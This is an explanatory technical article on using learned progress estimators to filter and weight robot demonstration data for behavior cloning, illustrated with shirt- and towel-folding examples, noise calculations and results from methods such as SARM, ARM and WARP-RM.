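# Using progress estimators to filter demonstrations and weight imitation learning

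## What progress weighting does and what it starts from

Progress weighting trains a robot on recorded demonstrations, weighting each part of a recording by how far it moves the task forward. A demonstration is a recorded run of a task, usually by a person steering the robot's arms by remote control. It contains the camera images, joint sensor readings and operator's commands at each moment. Training on these recordings produces a policy, a model that chooses actions from observations. Ordinary training treats every recorded second alike. Progress weighting first runs a second model, a progress estimator, over the video to predict how much of the task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes in that prediction then determine how much the policy learns from each second. Most of the work so far is on robot arms, and a good deal of it is on folding laundry.

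### Behavior cloning copies the bad seconds too

The training method underneath is behavior cloning: supervised learning with the observations as inputs and the operator's actions as the right answers. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as a regression problem, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, count it, with imitation learning generally, as the main basis of large-scale robot control today. For $N$ recorded pairs of an observation $o_i$ and an action $a_i$, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, define the loss as

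$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}, \qquad \ell_i = \ell(\pi_\theta(o_i), a_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action lies from the recorded one (squared error for continuous actions, cross-entropy for discrete ones). For policies that output a probability distribution, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the usual choice of $\ell$ as the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action.

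This is a plain average, so a pair from a confident grasp and a pair from the moment the operator loses hold of the shirt each have weight $1/N$. Neither pair records whether the action helped. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* that cloning assumes the training data are optimal, which real collections rarely are.

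A policy can learn a flaw that only one operator showed. Suppose ten operators bring the gripper to the same spot above a shirt's hem. Nine close it at once, and the tenth waits nine seconds before closing it. Cut into one-second pieces, the recordings contain ten closings and nine waits, all starting from nearly the same image. A policy that minimizes negative log-likelihood matches these frequencies, so it waits with probability 9/19, or 47%, although only one operator in ten waited. A policy that minimizes squared error averages the actions and closes the gripper at about half speed, which no operator did.

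The average is therefore over time, so slow behavior makes up more of it. Stalls can be long, and in one real-robot recording in *Event2Reward* (2026), a fork stays on the table through 26.4 seconds of repeated grasp attempts before the task moves on.

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how closely policies copy their demonstrators on Square, a simulated task in which a robot places a square nut on a rod. They trained some policies on 100 demonstrations from two experienced operators and others on 100 from two inexperienced ones. Policies trained on the inexperienced pair paused for 22% of an average run, compared with 8% for the others, and grasped the nut more than once in 27% of runs, compared with 9%. When a single grasp was enough, they took 1.95 times as long to get from grasp to success; in the operators' own recordings, the ratio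 was 1.74. The policies seem to pause more than the inexperienced operators themselves, who paused only 5% and 11% of the time. Part of that difference is probably due to how the runs were measured, because the policy figures include failed runs of up to 100 seconds, while the demonstration figures stop at the first success. When Guo and colleagues combined equal numbers of demonstrations from the two pairs, the inexperienced operators' longer recordings supplied 66% of the training sequences.

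### Action chunks, progress gain and weights

Most current policies predict several actions at once. An action chunk is a short run of consecutive actions, often about a second long, that the policy outputs from a single observation and the robot then carries out. Park and Levine write the policy as $\pi(a_{t:t+k-1} \mid s_t)$, a distribution over the next $k$ actions given the state at time $t$. Their simulated robots acted 50 times a second. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with an endless supply of fresh training data, while policies that used chunks of 25 actions worked. Why chunks help so much is only partly understood, but the policy makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate, and human motion follows plans that a single observation does not reveal. A chunk is the natural unit for progress weighting to score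 because it is the smallest unit the policy commits to.

The score is the progress gain, predicted progress at the end of the chunk minus predicted progress at its start:

$$g_t = \phi(o_{t+\Delta}) - \phi(o_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the estimator's output and $\Delta$ the length of the chunk. A chunk that takes the task from 0.40 to 0.44 has a gain of +0.04. A rule then converts each gain into a weight $w_i$, a number that multiplies that chunk's loss, and the plain average becomes a weighted one:

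$$\mathcal{L}_{w}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\pi_\theta(o_i), a_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Filtering gives each chunk a weight of 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it, and retention is the share of chunks (or of whole episodes) kept. Weighting in the narrower sense allows any nonnegative number. Reward-aligned behavior cloning (RA-BC), which Chen and colleagues introduced, maps gains onto a sliding scale from 0 to 1, while *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses high, intermediate and low weights. None of these weights is negative, so removing a fumble from the loss gives the policy no instruction for that moment, which is weaker than telling it to avoid the fumble.

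The estimator learns from labelled video, and the labelling method affects the mistakes it will make. The simplest label is elapsed time, so a frame 40% of the way through a successful recording gets the value 0.4. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), states the underlying assumption that later frames are closer to completion. This assumption fails whenever an operator pauses or drops something, and Chen and colleagues point out that time-based labels can give the same fully flattened shirt anything from 0.2 to 0.8. They had annotators mark where each stage of the folding begins and ends, gave each stage a fixed share of the scale, and made the label rise evenly with time within the stage. Labels then match across recordings at the stage boundaries, though they still rise when an operator stands still in mid-stage. Labels that compare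 moments within a video don't need an absolute scale. For *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators only whether a stretch of video was progressing, regressing or stagnant. For *WARP-RM*, Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) used no annotators. They replayed successful demonstrations at varying speeds, sometimes backwards, and trained a model to predict how far and in which direction the video had moved. They concede that reversed playback only approximates a real setback. For example, a reversed video of a gripper placing a shirt differs from a video of a shirt slipping out of the gripper.

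### Five seconds of shirt folding

This example uses five consecutive one-second chunks from one episode of shirt folding. Predicted progress is 0.40 at the start of the first chunk. The numbers are invented, but the events are ordinary.

| Chunk | What happens | Predicted progress | Gain | What an ideal curator would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advance: the operator folds a sleeve inward | 0.40 to 0.44 | +0.04 | Keep |
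| 2 | Slow advance: the operator straightens the hem | 0.44 to 0.45 | +0.01 | Keep, if the slowness is care |
| 3 | Stall: the grippers hover | 0.45 to 0.45 | 0.00 | Remove, unless the pause prepares the next grasp |
| 4 | Drop: the shirt slips and a fold comes undone | 0.45 to 0.42 | −0.03 | Remove |
| 5 | Recovery: the operator picks it up and restores the fold | 0.42 to 0.45 | +0.03 | Keep at full weight |

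Plain cloning gives each of the five chunks 20% of the total weight in the loss. Keeping only the chunks with positive gains leaves chunks 1, 2 and 5, which are 60% of the data, and weights them equally. If the weights are proportional to the positive gains, chunk 1 gets 50% of the total weight, chunk 5 gets 37.5%, and chunk 2, the slow advance, gets 12.5%.

Chunk 5 can be useful training data because it shows a recovery, even though it only returns the shirt to where it was before the drop and chunks 4 and 5 together achieve nothing. A trained policy will make errors of its own. *Physical AI* gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to observations unlike any in the training data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists this problem, covariate shift, among the main obstacles to deploying cloned policies. One established remedy is to gather corrective behavior at the states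 the learned policy itself visits, an approach that *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) traces to work by Ross and colleagues in 2011, but this takes extra sessions with an expert. A recovery in an ordinary demonstration supplies a little of the same material without those sessions, because the operator's mistake puts the robot in a bad state and the operator then shows a way out. Yu and colleagues draw this comparison, and Mao and colleagues kept even their slow episodes because of the recoveries in them.

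Weighting each chunk separately lets the curator keep the recovery without the drop. Setting the weight of chunk 4 to zero removes the actions that lost the shirt, while the image of the dropped shirt stays in the data as the observation from which chunk 5 starts. Selecting whole episodes either keeps the drop or loses the recovery. It can also waste a lot of good data, because many steps in a failed run are good. Wu and colleagues cite SayCan, a robot project that collected 276,000 episodes and kept 12,000. In their example of a failed run with good steps, an arm grasps a cabinet's handle properly and then fails to open the door.

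Some drops are not followed by a recovery. In one recording in *Event2Reward*, for example, a moka pot falls behind a stove and stays there until the end. Little of a recording is worth keeping after such an event.

Chunks 2 and 3 are harder to judge because a small gain can mean the operator was either hesitating or being careful. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that a cloned policy often idled at critical points where the expert data contained small actions, and that such pauses in expert data often mark states that demand precision. A curator who deletes every near-zero gain may therefore delete the moments when the operator was lining up a critical grasp. Ideally, a curator would look at what each pause was for, but the "unless" in the third row of the table is hard to turn into a formula.

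### Where the weights used to come from

Weighted imitation is older than progress estimators. In the 2000s, robot-learning researchers fit policies to recorded actions, giving more weight to actions that had earned more reward. Work in the 2010s refined the weights. Mao and colleagues trace current methods to advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and its relatives, which weight an action by how much better it is than what the behavior policy (whoever produced the data) does on average in the same state.

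All of these methods needed a reward from the environment. A simulator can easily compute one at each step because it tracks the position of every object, but a camera over a table doesn't provide one. Mao and colleagues call the dependence on explicit rewards the critical bottleneck of the older methods in real, vision-based settings. Chen and colleagues add that these methods often assumed full knowledge of the state and a well-trained critic, the model that estimates how good an action is.

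Researchers have tried several substitutes. Wu and colleagues scored segments of failed runs by their similarity to expert segments, discarded those below a threshold, and used the remaining scores as cloning weights. This required no reward and no new interaction. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also avoids a learned reward model, and uses a graph to weight data by how much it reduces the number of steps still needed. Progress estimators can be applied most widely because, once trained, they need only video. However, they replace the measured quantities of older methods with a learned estimate, and the weighting formula uses that estimate even when it is wrong.

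### What would reveal a wrong score?

Suppose the estimator misses the drop in chunk 4 and outputs 0.45 instead of 0.42. The gain of chunk 4 becomes 0.00 instead of −0.03, and the gain of chunk 5 also becomes 0.00 because it starts from the same misread frame. A filter that keeps only positive gains still removes the drop, by luck, but now it also removes the recovery, the only second of the five that shows the policy what to do with a dropped shirt.

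This error will not show up in training, because the loss still falls as usual on the chunks that remain, and a held-out set of demonstrations scored by the same estimator contains the same error. Even without weighting, loss on recorded data is a poor guide to behavior. Park and Levine trained policies with almost indistinguishable training and validation losses whose task performance differed substantially. Clean demonstrations are also a poor test of the estimator, because progress and elapsed time rise together in them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built only from such runs cannot show which of the two a model tracks.

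A robot that keeps learning while it acts may discover the estimator's errors. If the estimator overrates an action, the policy tries that action more often, and the consequences appear in new recordings. When the data is fixed, the policy tries nothing during training, so the wrong weight enters the loss and no new recordings can reveal the error.

That leaves evidence from outside the training loop, such as human judgments of the same video or rollouts, in which the finished policy performs the task. Both have gaps. A rollout tests all the weights at once, so a policy can improve because the stalls are gone even if it has lost some recoveries. Yu and colleagues compared their scores with independent annotations and found that the scores separate mistakes from productive stretches fairly well, but they state that this does not show that the filter keeps useful recoveries.

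## Turning progress predictions into a score for each action

The progress gain is the completion fraction at the end of the chunk minus the fraction at the start. SARM outputs this fraction, but ARM outputs only a direction and WARP-RM outputs a speed, so each of those two needs its own scoring method. The scoring method matters because a one-second chunk moves a long task forward by only one or two percent, and an estimator that tracks the whole task well can still get the sign of such a small change wrong.

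### Level, direction and speed

SARM consists of two networks. One picks the stage the task has reached, and the other estimates $\hat\tau$, the fraction of that stage already done. The completion fraction is

$$\hat{y} = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k\,\hat\tau$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is the share of the scale that belongs to stage $k$ and $P_{k-1}$ is the sum of the shares before it. Chen and colleagues set each share to the average fraction of an episode that operators spent on the stage. In their 500 coarsely annotated shirt-folding episodes, picking up the shirt and moving it to the center took 5% each, flattening took 25%, folding 55%, and putting the shirt away 10%. A shirt halfway through the folding stage therefore gets 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

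Each stage's share of progress is based on the time it takes, so an average operator progresses at about the same rate in every stage, and the gain over a fixed period shows how fast an operator is working. Chen and colleagues measure gains over chunks of 25 actions, which last 0.83 seconds at 30 frames a second. At a gain of 0.01 per chunk, an episode would take 83 seconds. They treat this as roughly the pace of a 90-second episode, which only the fastest 5% of their demonstrations reached.

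The weak point is the stage network, which selects only the most probable stage. A shirt that is 60% flattened has a progress of 0.25. If the network switches to "folding" for a single frame, progress jumps to at least 0.35. A chunk that ends on that frame then gets a gain of at least +0.10, ten times the gain of a fast chunk, and a chunk that starts on it gets a large negative gain. When Mao and colleagues ran SARM on towel folding, its progress curves showed abrupt steps at the stage boundaries.

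ARM classifies the change from each frame to the next as progressing (+1), stagnant (0) or regressing (−1), without dividing the task into stages. Its input is five frames, one second apart and all from the past. A second output estimates the probability that the task is finished. Mao and colleagues set progress to 1 at the moment of completion and add up the labels to calculate progress at earlier points. In one of their examples, progress falls within a second from 86.15% (56/65) to 84.62% (55/65), so each label in that episode was apparently worth 1/65 of the task. The chunk score is again the difference between two points on the progress curve. A wrong label shifts every earlier point on the curve, but the shift cancels out in the score of any chunk that doesn't contain the error.

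WARP-RM takes 32 frames spaced 1.5 seconds apart, which cover 46.5 seconds of video. For each frame it predicts $\hat{y}_j$, the distance the video has moved since the first frame, in units that make ordinary forward playback run from 0 to 1 over the window. Yu and colleagues turn neighboring predictions into a velocity:

$$v_j = 31\,(\hat{y}_j - \hat{y}_{j-1})$$

In ordinary playback each step adds 1/31, so the velocity is 1. A stall gives about 0 and a setback gives a negative number. Yu and colleagues then slide the window along the recording one frame at a time and average all the velocities that cover each moment, up to 1,395 of them. They score each chunk by the averaged velocity at its last frame.

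A velocity of 1 is the average pace of the reference demonstrations. For these, Yu and colleagues chose their 1,950 shortest shirt-folding episodes, which average 53 seconds. Their full pool of 6,473 episodes averages 78 seconds, so a typical recording in it has a velocity of about 0.7. Using short episodes also limits a flaw in the labels. Because the labels measure position in the recording, they count a pause in a reference demonstration as progress, and short recordings leave less time for pauses.

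The five invented seconds of shirt folding from the previous section would give these outputs if each estimator were perfect and the reference demonstrations lasted 60 seconds:

| Chunk | Completion gain | Three-way label | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advance | +0.04 | +1 | 2.4 |
| 2. Slow advance | +0.01 | +1 | 0.6 |
| 3. Stall | 0.00 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4. Drop | −0.03 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 5. Recovery | +0.03 | +1 | 1.8 |

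The velocity is the gain multiplied by 60, so without errors the first and last columns contain the same information. The three-way label discards the size of the change, so the slow work on the hem in chunk 2 rightly gets as much credit as the sleeve fold in chunk 1, but an operator who is slow without needing to be gets the same credit.

### The noise in a difference

Suppose each prediction is the true progress $p_t$ plus an error $e_t$. The gain is then

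$$g_t = (p_{t+\Delta} - p_t) + (e_{t+\Delta} - e_t)$$

If the errors have a typical size $\sigma$, and the errors at the two ends of the chunk have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the second bracket is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2$. The typical error of the gain is the square root of that:

$$\sigma_g = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If the two predictions have independent errors ($\rho = 0$), their difference has about 1.4 times as much noise as a single prediction. If the errors are identical ($\rho = 1$), they cancel.

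Chen and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.009 for SARM on held-out shirt-folding demonstrations. Its square root, about 0.095, is the typical error of one prediction. That is accurate enough to tell a half-folded shirt from a finished one. But in a 60-second task with steady progress, one second adds only 1/60, or about 0.017. If the errors in two predictions are independent, the difference between the predictions has a typical error of 0.095 × 1.41 = 0.134, about eight times the true gain over one second.

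For the noise to shrink to the size of the signal, $\rho$ must satisfy

$$0.095\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} = 0.017$$

which gives a correlation of about 0.985. Even that is a low bar. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in six seconds of steady, useful work will still get a negative gain. Halving the noise again takes a correlation of about 0.996.

Correlations that high are plausible between neighboring predictions. SARM's input is the first frame of the episode plus eight recent frames at one-second intervals. When the window moves forward by one 25-frame chunk, seven of the eight recent frames land within a sixth of a second of a frame in the old window. The shirt, lighting and operator also stay the same, so whatever causes an error at the start of a chunk probably causes a similar one at the end. The correlation breaks down when something changes abruptly, such as when the stage network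 switches stages or a gripper covers the shirt, and these are often the moments a curator cares about.

The squared error alone doesn't determine the correlation $\rho$. An estimator that rated every red shirt 0.095 too high and every blue shirt 0.095 too low, from the first frame to the last, would still give perfect gains. If its error instead jumped between 0.095 too high and 0.095 too low from frame to frame, the squared error would be the same but the gains would be useless. A lower squared error on the completion fraction does reduce the correlation needed. On 50 towel-folding recordings, Mao and colleagues measured squared errors of 0.0014 for ARM and 0.0059 for SARM. For a 60-second task, noise then equals signal when $\rho$ is about 0.90 for ARM and 0.98 for SARM. An error measured on the gains themselves would be more useful for weighting.

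Another way to reduce the noise is to predict the change directly. In *χ₀*, a system for folding and hanging clothes, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) argue that subtracting two independent progress predictions amplifies the noise in each frame. Their estimator takes both images at once and outputs the relative progress from the first to the second. During training, they randomly vary the time between the images so that the model doesn't become tied to one interval. The model still makes errors, but one per chunk instead of two, and it can compare the images when making its prediction. ARM takes a similar approach. *RARM* (2026) leaves the jitter in the scores but rewards only confident forward progress.

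WARP-RM's averaging helps less than 1,395 windows might suggest. If $n$ estimates have the same typical error $s$ and every pair has a correlation $r$, the error of their average is

$$s\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}$$

If the errors of different windows have a correlation of $r = 0.5$, averaging leaves at least 71% of the original error, however many windows are averaged. Errors from windows that share most of their video are probably at least that correlated. Averaging mostly removes the jitter that depends on exactly where a window starts.

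### How long should the window be?

Two lengths are easy to confuse here: how much video the estimator takes in, and how long a stretch the score covers.

Chen and colleagues tested the first by changing the gap between SARM's input frames. They measured the model's error on demonstrations and checked whether its output correctly sorted 36 robot rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures.

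| Gap between frames | Approximate span | Mean squared error | Rollouts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 s | 0.015 | 27 of 36 |
| 1 s | 8 s | 0.009 | 35 of 36 |
| 2 s | 16 s | 0.022 | 28 of 36 |

Frames half a second apart look nearly alike and cover too little history, while frames two seconds apart can miss what happened in between. But the experiment changes span and spacing together, so it can't separate their effects. In a second test, which held the span at about eight seconds, four frames did worse than eight, and twelve did no better than eight. WARP-RM covers almost six times as much video at a wider spacing. In simulation, Yu and colleagues shortened the spacing to half a second, which gave a window of 15.5 seconds. The right values seem to depend on the model and the task.

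The length of time each score covers involves a more basic trade-off. During steady work, the gain in progress grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows more slowly. For example, assuming SARM's error on a 60-second task and an error correlation that is 0.985 at one second and shrinks by the same factor with each further second, the gain over one second is 0.017, with a typical error of 0.016. Over four seconds, the gain is 0.067 and the typical error is 0.033. The chance that steady work gets a negative score therefore falls from about 16% to 2%.

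But the longer score also covers more events. In the shirt example, progress goes from 0.44 at the start of chunk 2 to 0.45 at the end of chunk 5. The four-second score is therefore +0.01, which looks like slow progress, even though the operator dropped the shirt and picked it up again. Chunks 4 and 5 together score exactly zero, which looks like a pause. As with whole episodes, the curator would have to keep or discard the drop and the recovery together.

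Sometimes the curator wants this blending. In the towel episode where ARM's curve dips from 86.15% to 84.62%, the robot is adjusting the towel's edge to prepare for the last fold, a step Mao and colleagues describe as necessary. ARM's curve closely matches the ground truth, but the action still gets the wrong weight. Its benefit comes several seconds later, so the score for that second is negative, and their weighting rule gives non-positive gains a weight of zero. A score that ran to the end of the final fold would probably be positive, but no single scoring interval suits both this adjustment and a dropped shirt.

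A score can keep some information about what happened inside its window. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* records two numbers for each chunk of length $N$, the net progress and the deepest dip below the starting level:

$$\Delta_t = p(s_{t+N}) - p(s_t), \qquad d_t = p(s_t) - \min_{t \le u \le t+N} p(s_u)$$

A chunk gets a positive weight only if its net progress is large enough and its dip is small enough. A chunk containing both the drop and the recovery has a net progress of 0.00 and a dip of 0.03. The dip distinguishes it from a pause, but its weight is still zero. The recovery gets a positive weight in chunks that start after the drop, where the gain is +0.03 and the dip is zero.

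The dip would be harder to use with a noisy learned estimator. A minimum over many frames picks out the frame with the most negative error, so even steady work would seem to contain a small setback. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning* avoids some of this problem because it takes its progress values from a graph and interpolates between the recorded states.

### Correcting for episode length

Completion runs from 0 to 1 in every episode, so it rises faster in shorter ones. If one operator folds a shirt steadily in 60 seconds and another in 120, completion rises by 0.0167 per second in the first episode and 0.0083 in the second. With weights proportional to these gains, each second of the fast episode gets twice the weight of a second of the slow one.

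Mao and colleagues considered this a distortion, one that makes training unstable when episode lengths vary a lot. Their length-adaptive gain is

$$\Delta G_t = (P_{t+H} - P_t)\cdot\frac{L_{\text{seq}}}{\bar{L}}$$

where $P$ is ARM's reconstructed progress, $H$ the length of the chunk, $L_{\text{seq}}$ the length of the episode and $\bar{L}$ the average length in the dataset. With an average of 90 seconds, the fast episode's gain becomes 0.0167 × 60/90 = 0.0111, and the slow one's becomes 0.0083 × 120/90, which is also 0.0111. The episode's length cancels, and every complete episode ends up with the same average gain per second.

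Whether this is fair depends on why the slow episode was slow. Suppose the second operator works exactly as fast as the first but hovers for 60 seconds in the middle. The raw gain is 0.0167 in the working seconds and zero in the hovering ones, so the raw score already handles the stall. The correction doubles the working seconds relative to the fast episode:

| Episode | Raw gain per working second | Corrected gain |
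|---|---|---|
| 60 s, steady | 0.0167 | 0.0111 |
| 120 s, steady at half speed | 0.0083 | 0.0111 |
| 120 s, with 60 s of hovering | 0.0167 | 0.0222 |

In the third episode, the operator's hovering increases the credit for identical work elsewhere. Mao and colleagues cap the weights, which limits this effect.

They corrected the gains because 163 of their 972 episodes were error-correction episodes, a kind of data that often comes in fragments. The average episode lasted 74 seconds. If a 15-second fragment has its own curve from 0 to 1, that curve climbs about five times as steeply as an average episode's, and the correction removes the difference. If the fragment instead keeps its place on the full scale, say from 0.8 to 1, its gains are already normal and the correction cuts them to about a fifth. Whether the correction is appropriate therefore depends on how the curve was drawn. The correction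 seems to have helped on towels, where their policy succeeded more often with the corrected gains.

SARM and WARP-RM, by contrast, treat speed as part of quality. This is reasonable when operators do the same job from similar starting points and differ mainly in how often they hesitate. Yu and colleagues describe episode length as a coarse proxy for quality, because their longer recordings tend to contain more hesitations and retries. An arm can also move quickly while it fumbles, so it matters which speed is measured. In their comparison with independent annotations, WARP-RM's velocity scored 0.83 at telling mistakes from productive work, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the speed of the robot's arms scored only 0.61.

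Speed is a poorer guide when the starting points differ. Chen and colleagues note that some shirts land nearly flat and others land tangled, which changes how many motions flattening takes, so a short episode may be partly luck. They also tried the simplest speed filter, keeping only the episodes that took under two minutes, which left 20 of the 200 hours. A policy trained by plain cloning on this subset folded a flattened shirt in 7 of 12 trials, compared with 1 of 12 for a policy trained on the full set. Both policies failed all 12 trials that started from a crumpled shirt. Chen and colleagues argue that a cutoff on duration can't emphasize demonstrations that require judgment, such as deciding whether a shirt is flat enough to fold. The cutoff may also have removed many of the difficult starts.

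Comparing the progress made in each second with the progress expected at that point in the task would be fairer. A slow step, such as threading a needle, would then score poorly only if it went more slowly than that step usually does. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a case study on robotic chess, scores a frame by the progress over the next second minus the progress predicted by a learned value function. But the value function must also be trained, and a three-billion-parameter one in that project memorized its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones.

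### The last frame or the whole chunk?

Once every frame has a velocity, a chunk's score can be the average over its frames or the value at its last frame. The average is the chunk's gain in progress in different units, because adding up velocity over a period gives the progress made in that period. The last frame's velocity measures how well the task is going when the chunk ends, regardless of what happened earlier in the chunk.

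Yu and colleagues trained shirt-folding policies with both scores and with a third version, which their project page describes as the average offset by one chunk. All three scores kept about 34% of the chunks.

| Score | Successes | Mean time when successful | Folds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity at the last frame | 19 of 20 | 118.8 s | 27.4 |
| Average over the chunk | 15 of 20 | 127.0 s | 17.4 |
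| Average, offset by one chunk | 14 of 20 | 124.2 s | 15.9 |

The last frame did best on every measure, but the samples are small. If the two policies were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about an 18% chance of a gap at least as large as 19 against 15, and about a 9% chance of one at least as large as 19 against 14. Yu and colleagues call the differences descriptive.

A possible explanation is that actions take time to show their effect. An operator may spend most of a second lining up a grasp and close the gripper only at the end. Averaging lowers the chunk's score because of the preparation, while using the last frame scores the whole chunk by the movement it leads into. WARP-RM's smoothing strengthens this effect because each velocity spans a 1.5-second gap between frames, so the value at the last frame partly reflects what happens after the chunk. Looking ahead doesn't seem to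 explain the whole advantage, though, because the offset average also looks ahead and it came last.

Cao and colleagues lean toward the start of the chunk instead. For offline reinforcement learning, they score a chunk by a discounted sum. If $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots, \delta_H$ are the changes in predicted progress over the chunk's $H$ steps, the score is

$$r = \delta_1 + \gamma\,\delta_2 + \gamma^2\,\delta_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\,\delta_H$$

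With $\gamma = 1$, the changes add up to the ordinary gain. With $\gamma$ below 1, early changes count for more than late ones.

The three scores differ most for a chunk that contains both a drop and a recovery. Suppose progress on the shirt falls by 0.03 in the first half of a chunk and rises by the same amount in the second. The ordinary gain is zero. The discounted sum is slightly negative because the loss came first. The velocity at the last frame can be strongly positive, and the policy then trains on the whole chunk, including the actions that dropped the shirt. Such chunks are common because training code usually starts a new chunk at every frame. A chunk that starts just before a drop can easily end during the recovery.

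## Discarding stalled and regressive segments

The most direct use of a progress score is to delete the training examples that score too low and train the policy on the rest with ordinary behavior cloning. On shirt folding, a policy trained this way almost always succeeded, while one trained without the filtering almost always failed. It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the progress score and how much from discarding such a large share of the data.

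### How to make the cut

A curator first picks the unit to accept or reject: a dataset, an episode, a segment of several seconds, or a single chunk. Larger units have less noisy scores but mix more good work with bad.

On real shirts, Yu and colleagues keep a one-second chunk only if WARP-RM's velocity at the chunk's last frame is above 1, the average pace of their reference demonstrations. This fixed threshold removes a larger share of a dataset with more hesitation. In simulation, they instead set each method's threshold so that 31.5% of the chunks remain. Fixing the share makes methods easier to compare, but it removes the same share of a dataset regardless of its quality.

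A threshold of 1 removes slow progress as well as stalls and setbacks. The five chunks of the shirt example have velocities of 2.4, 0.6, 0, −1.8 and 1.8, so the filter deletes the slow work on the hem (0.6) along with the stall (0) and the drop (−1.8). A threshold of 0 would keep the work on the hem.

The curator should delete chunks from the list of training examples and leave the recordings intact. If someone cut a stall out of a recording and joined the ends, a chunk starting just before the cut would combine actions from both sides into a motion the operator never made.

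Rejected chunks should also be deleted before the training code forms batches. Yu and colleagues used batches of 32 in simulation. If they had kept the rejected chunks with a weight of zero, an average batch would have contained only 10 chunks that counted, and each training step would have been about 1.8 times as noisy. Deleting them in advance keeps every batch full, but training then repeats the remaining chunks more often. A run of 30,000 steps draws 960,000 chunks. The 17.5 hours of simulated demonstrations contain about 1.9 million starting frames, so plain cloning drew about one chunk for every two frames, while training on the filtered data drew each of the 600,000 remaining chunks about 1.6 times.

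### Selecting whole datasets and episodes

Earlier work often used progress estimators to select units larger than segments. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used a general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the estimator without training it on robot data. Their method, Generative Value Learning, gives the model the first frame of a video, then 30 shuffled frames, and has it estimate how complete the task is in each. Shuffling matters because the model tended to output steadily rising numbers when the frames were in order, whatever the video showed.

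They then compared the predictions with time. If $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's place in the video and its place when the frames are sorted by predicted progress, the usual rank correlation for $n$ frames is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when predicted progress rises with every frame, about 0 when the predictions are unrelated to time, and −1 when they fall with every frame.

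Ma and colleagues averaged this correlation over 20 episodes from each of 50 public robot datasets. RT-1, which human operators recorded with a fairly fixed camera, scored 0.74. RoboNet, which robots collected without an operator, scored −0.85. DROID, a large set of household tasks, scored −0.01, and many of the low-scoring episodes that Ma and colleagues looked at had poor camera angles or an arm blocking the view. A low correlation can therefore mean a bad demonstration or a poor view of a good one. Both are reasons to drop an episode when training from images.

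To test episode selection, Ma and colleagues ran a policy that succeeded about half the time on six simulated two-armed tasks and recorded 1,000 episodes of each. Keeping episodes with a correlation above 0.5 separated successes from failures with 71% accuracy, or 75% when the model was also given one solved example. Policies trained on the selected episodes beat policies trained on all the episodes at every threshold from 0 to 0.75, though performance dipped slightly at 0.75, where little data remained.

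That experiment tests the removal of failed episodes, but the correlation is much less useful for finding stalls and setbacks inside successful ones. In a 60-second episode, 30 frames are two seconds apart. If predicted progress ran backwards through six consecutive frames, or 12 seconds of the episode, and was perfect everywhere else, the correlation would still be 0.98.

Ma and colleagues also weighted single steps by the change in predicted progress, on seven real tasks with 10 trials each. Weighting improved four tasks, left one unchanged and made two worse. The total scores were 40.2 out of 70 with weighting and 37.5 without (the fractions presumably reflect partial credit), too small a difference to show whether weighting helps overall. The two tasks that got worse, opening a drawer and removing gears, had the lowest correlations, 0.09 and 0.19, because the overhead camera couldn't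 capture their progress clearly. A low correlation on successful demonstrations is a good reason not to use an estimator's scores at all.

### One-second chunks of shirt folding

WARP-BC applies behavior cloning to the chunks that WARP-RM selects. In the real-shirt task, it also weights each selected chunk by its velocity, so a chunk at twice the reference pace counts twice. Yu and colleagues tested it on a two-armed robot that had to take a crumpled shirt from a bin, flatten it, fold it and move it to a corner of the table within 240 seconds. They built three datasets by capping episode length, their rough proxy for quality, at 60, 90 and 120 seconds. They ran 20 trials of each policy.

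| Longest episode | Hours recorded | Plain cloning: successes | Plain cloning: folds per hour | WARP-BC: chunks kept | WARP-BC: successes | WARP-BC: folds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 36.1 | 20 of 20 | 31.6 | 35.7% | 20 of 20 | 56.3 |
| 90 s | 71.3 | 2 of 20 | 1.5 | 34.4% | 19 of 20 | 27.4 |
| 120 s | 139.7 | 0 of 20 | 0.0 | 22.5% | 14 of 20 | 16.3 |

Plain cloning's performance collapses once the 60-to-90-second episodes are added to the data. Yu and colleagues saw these policies get stuck making small, repeated adjustments until time ran out. The time limit may exaggerate the collapse somewhat. On the middle dataset, the two successful folds took 199 seconds on average, so a slightly slower policy would have counted as a failure.

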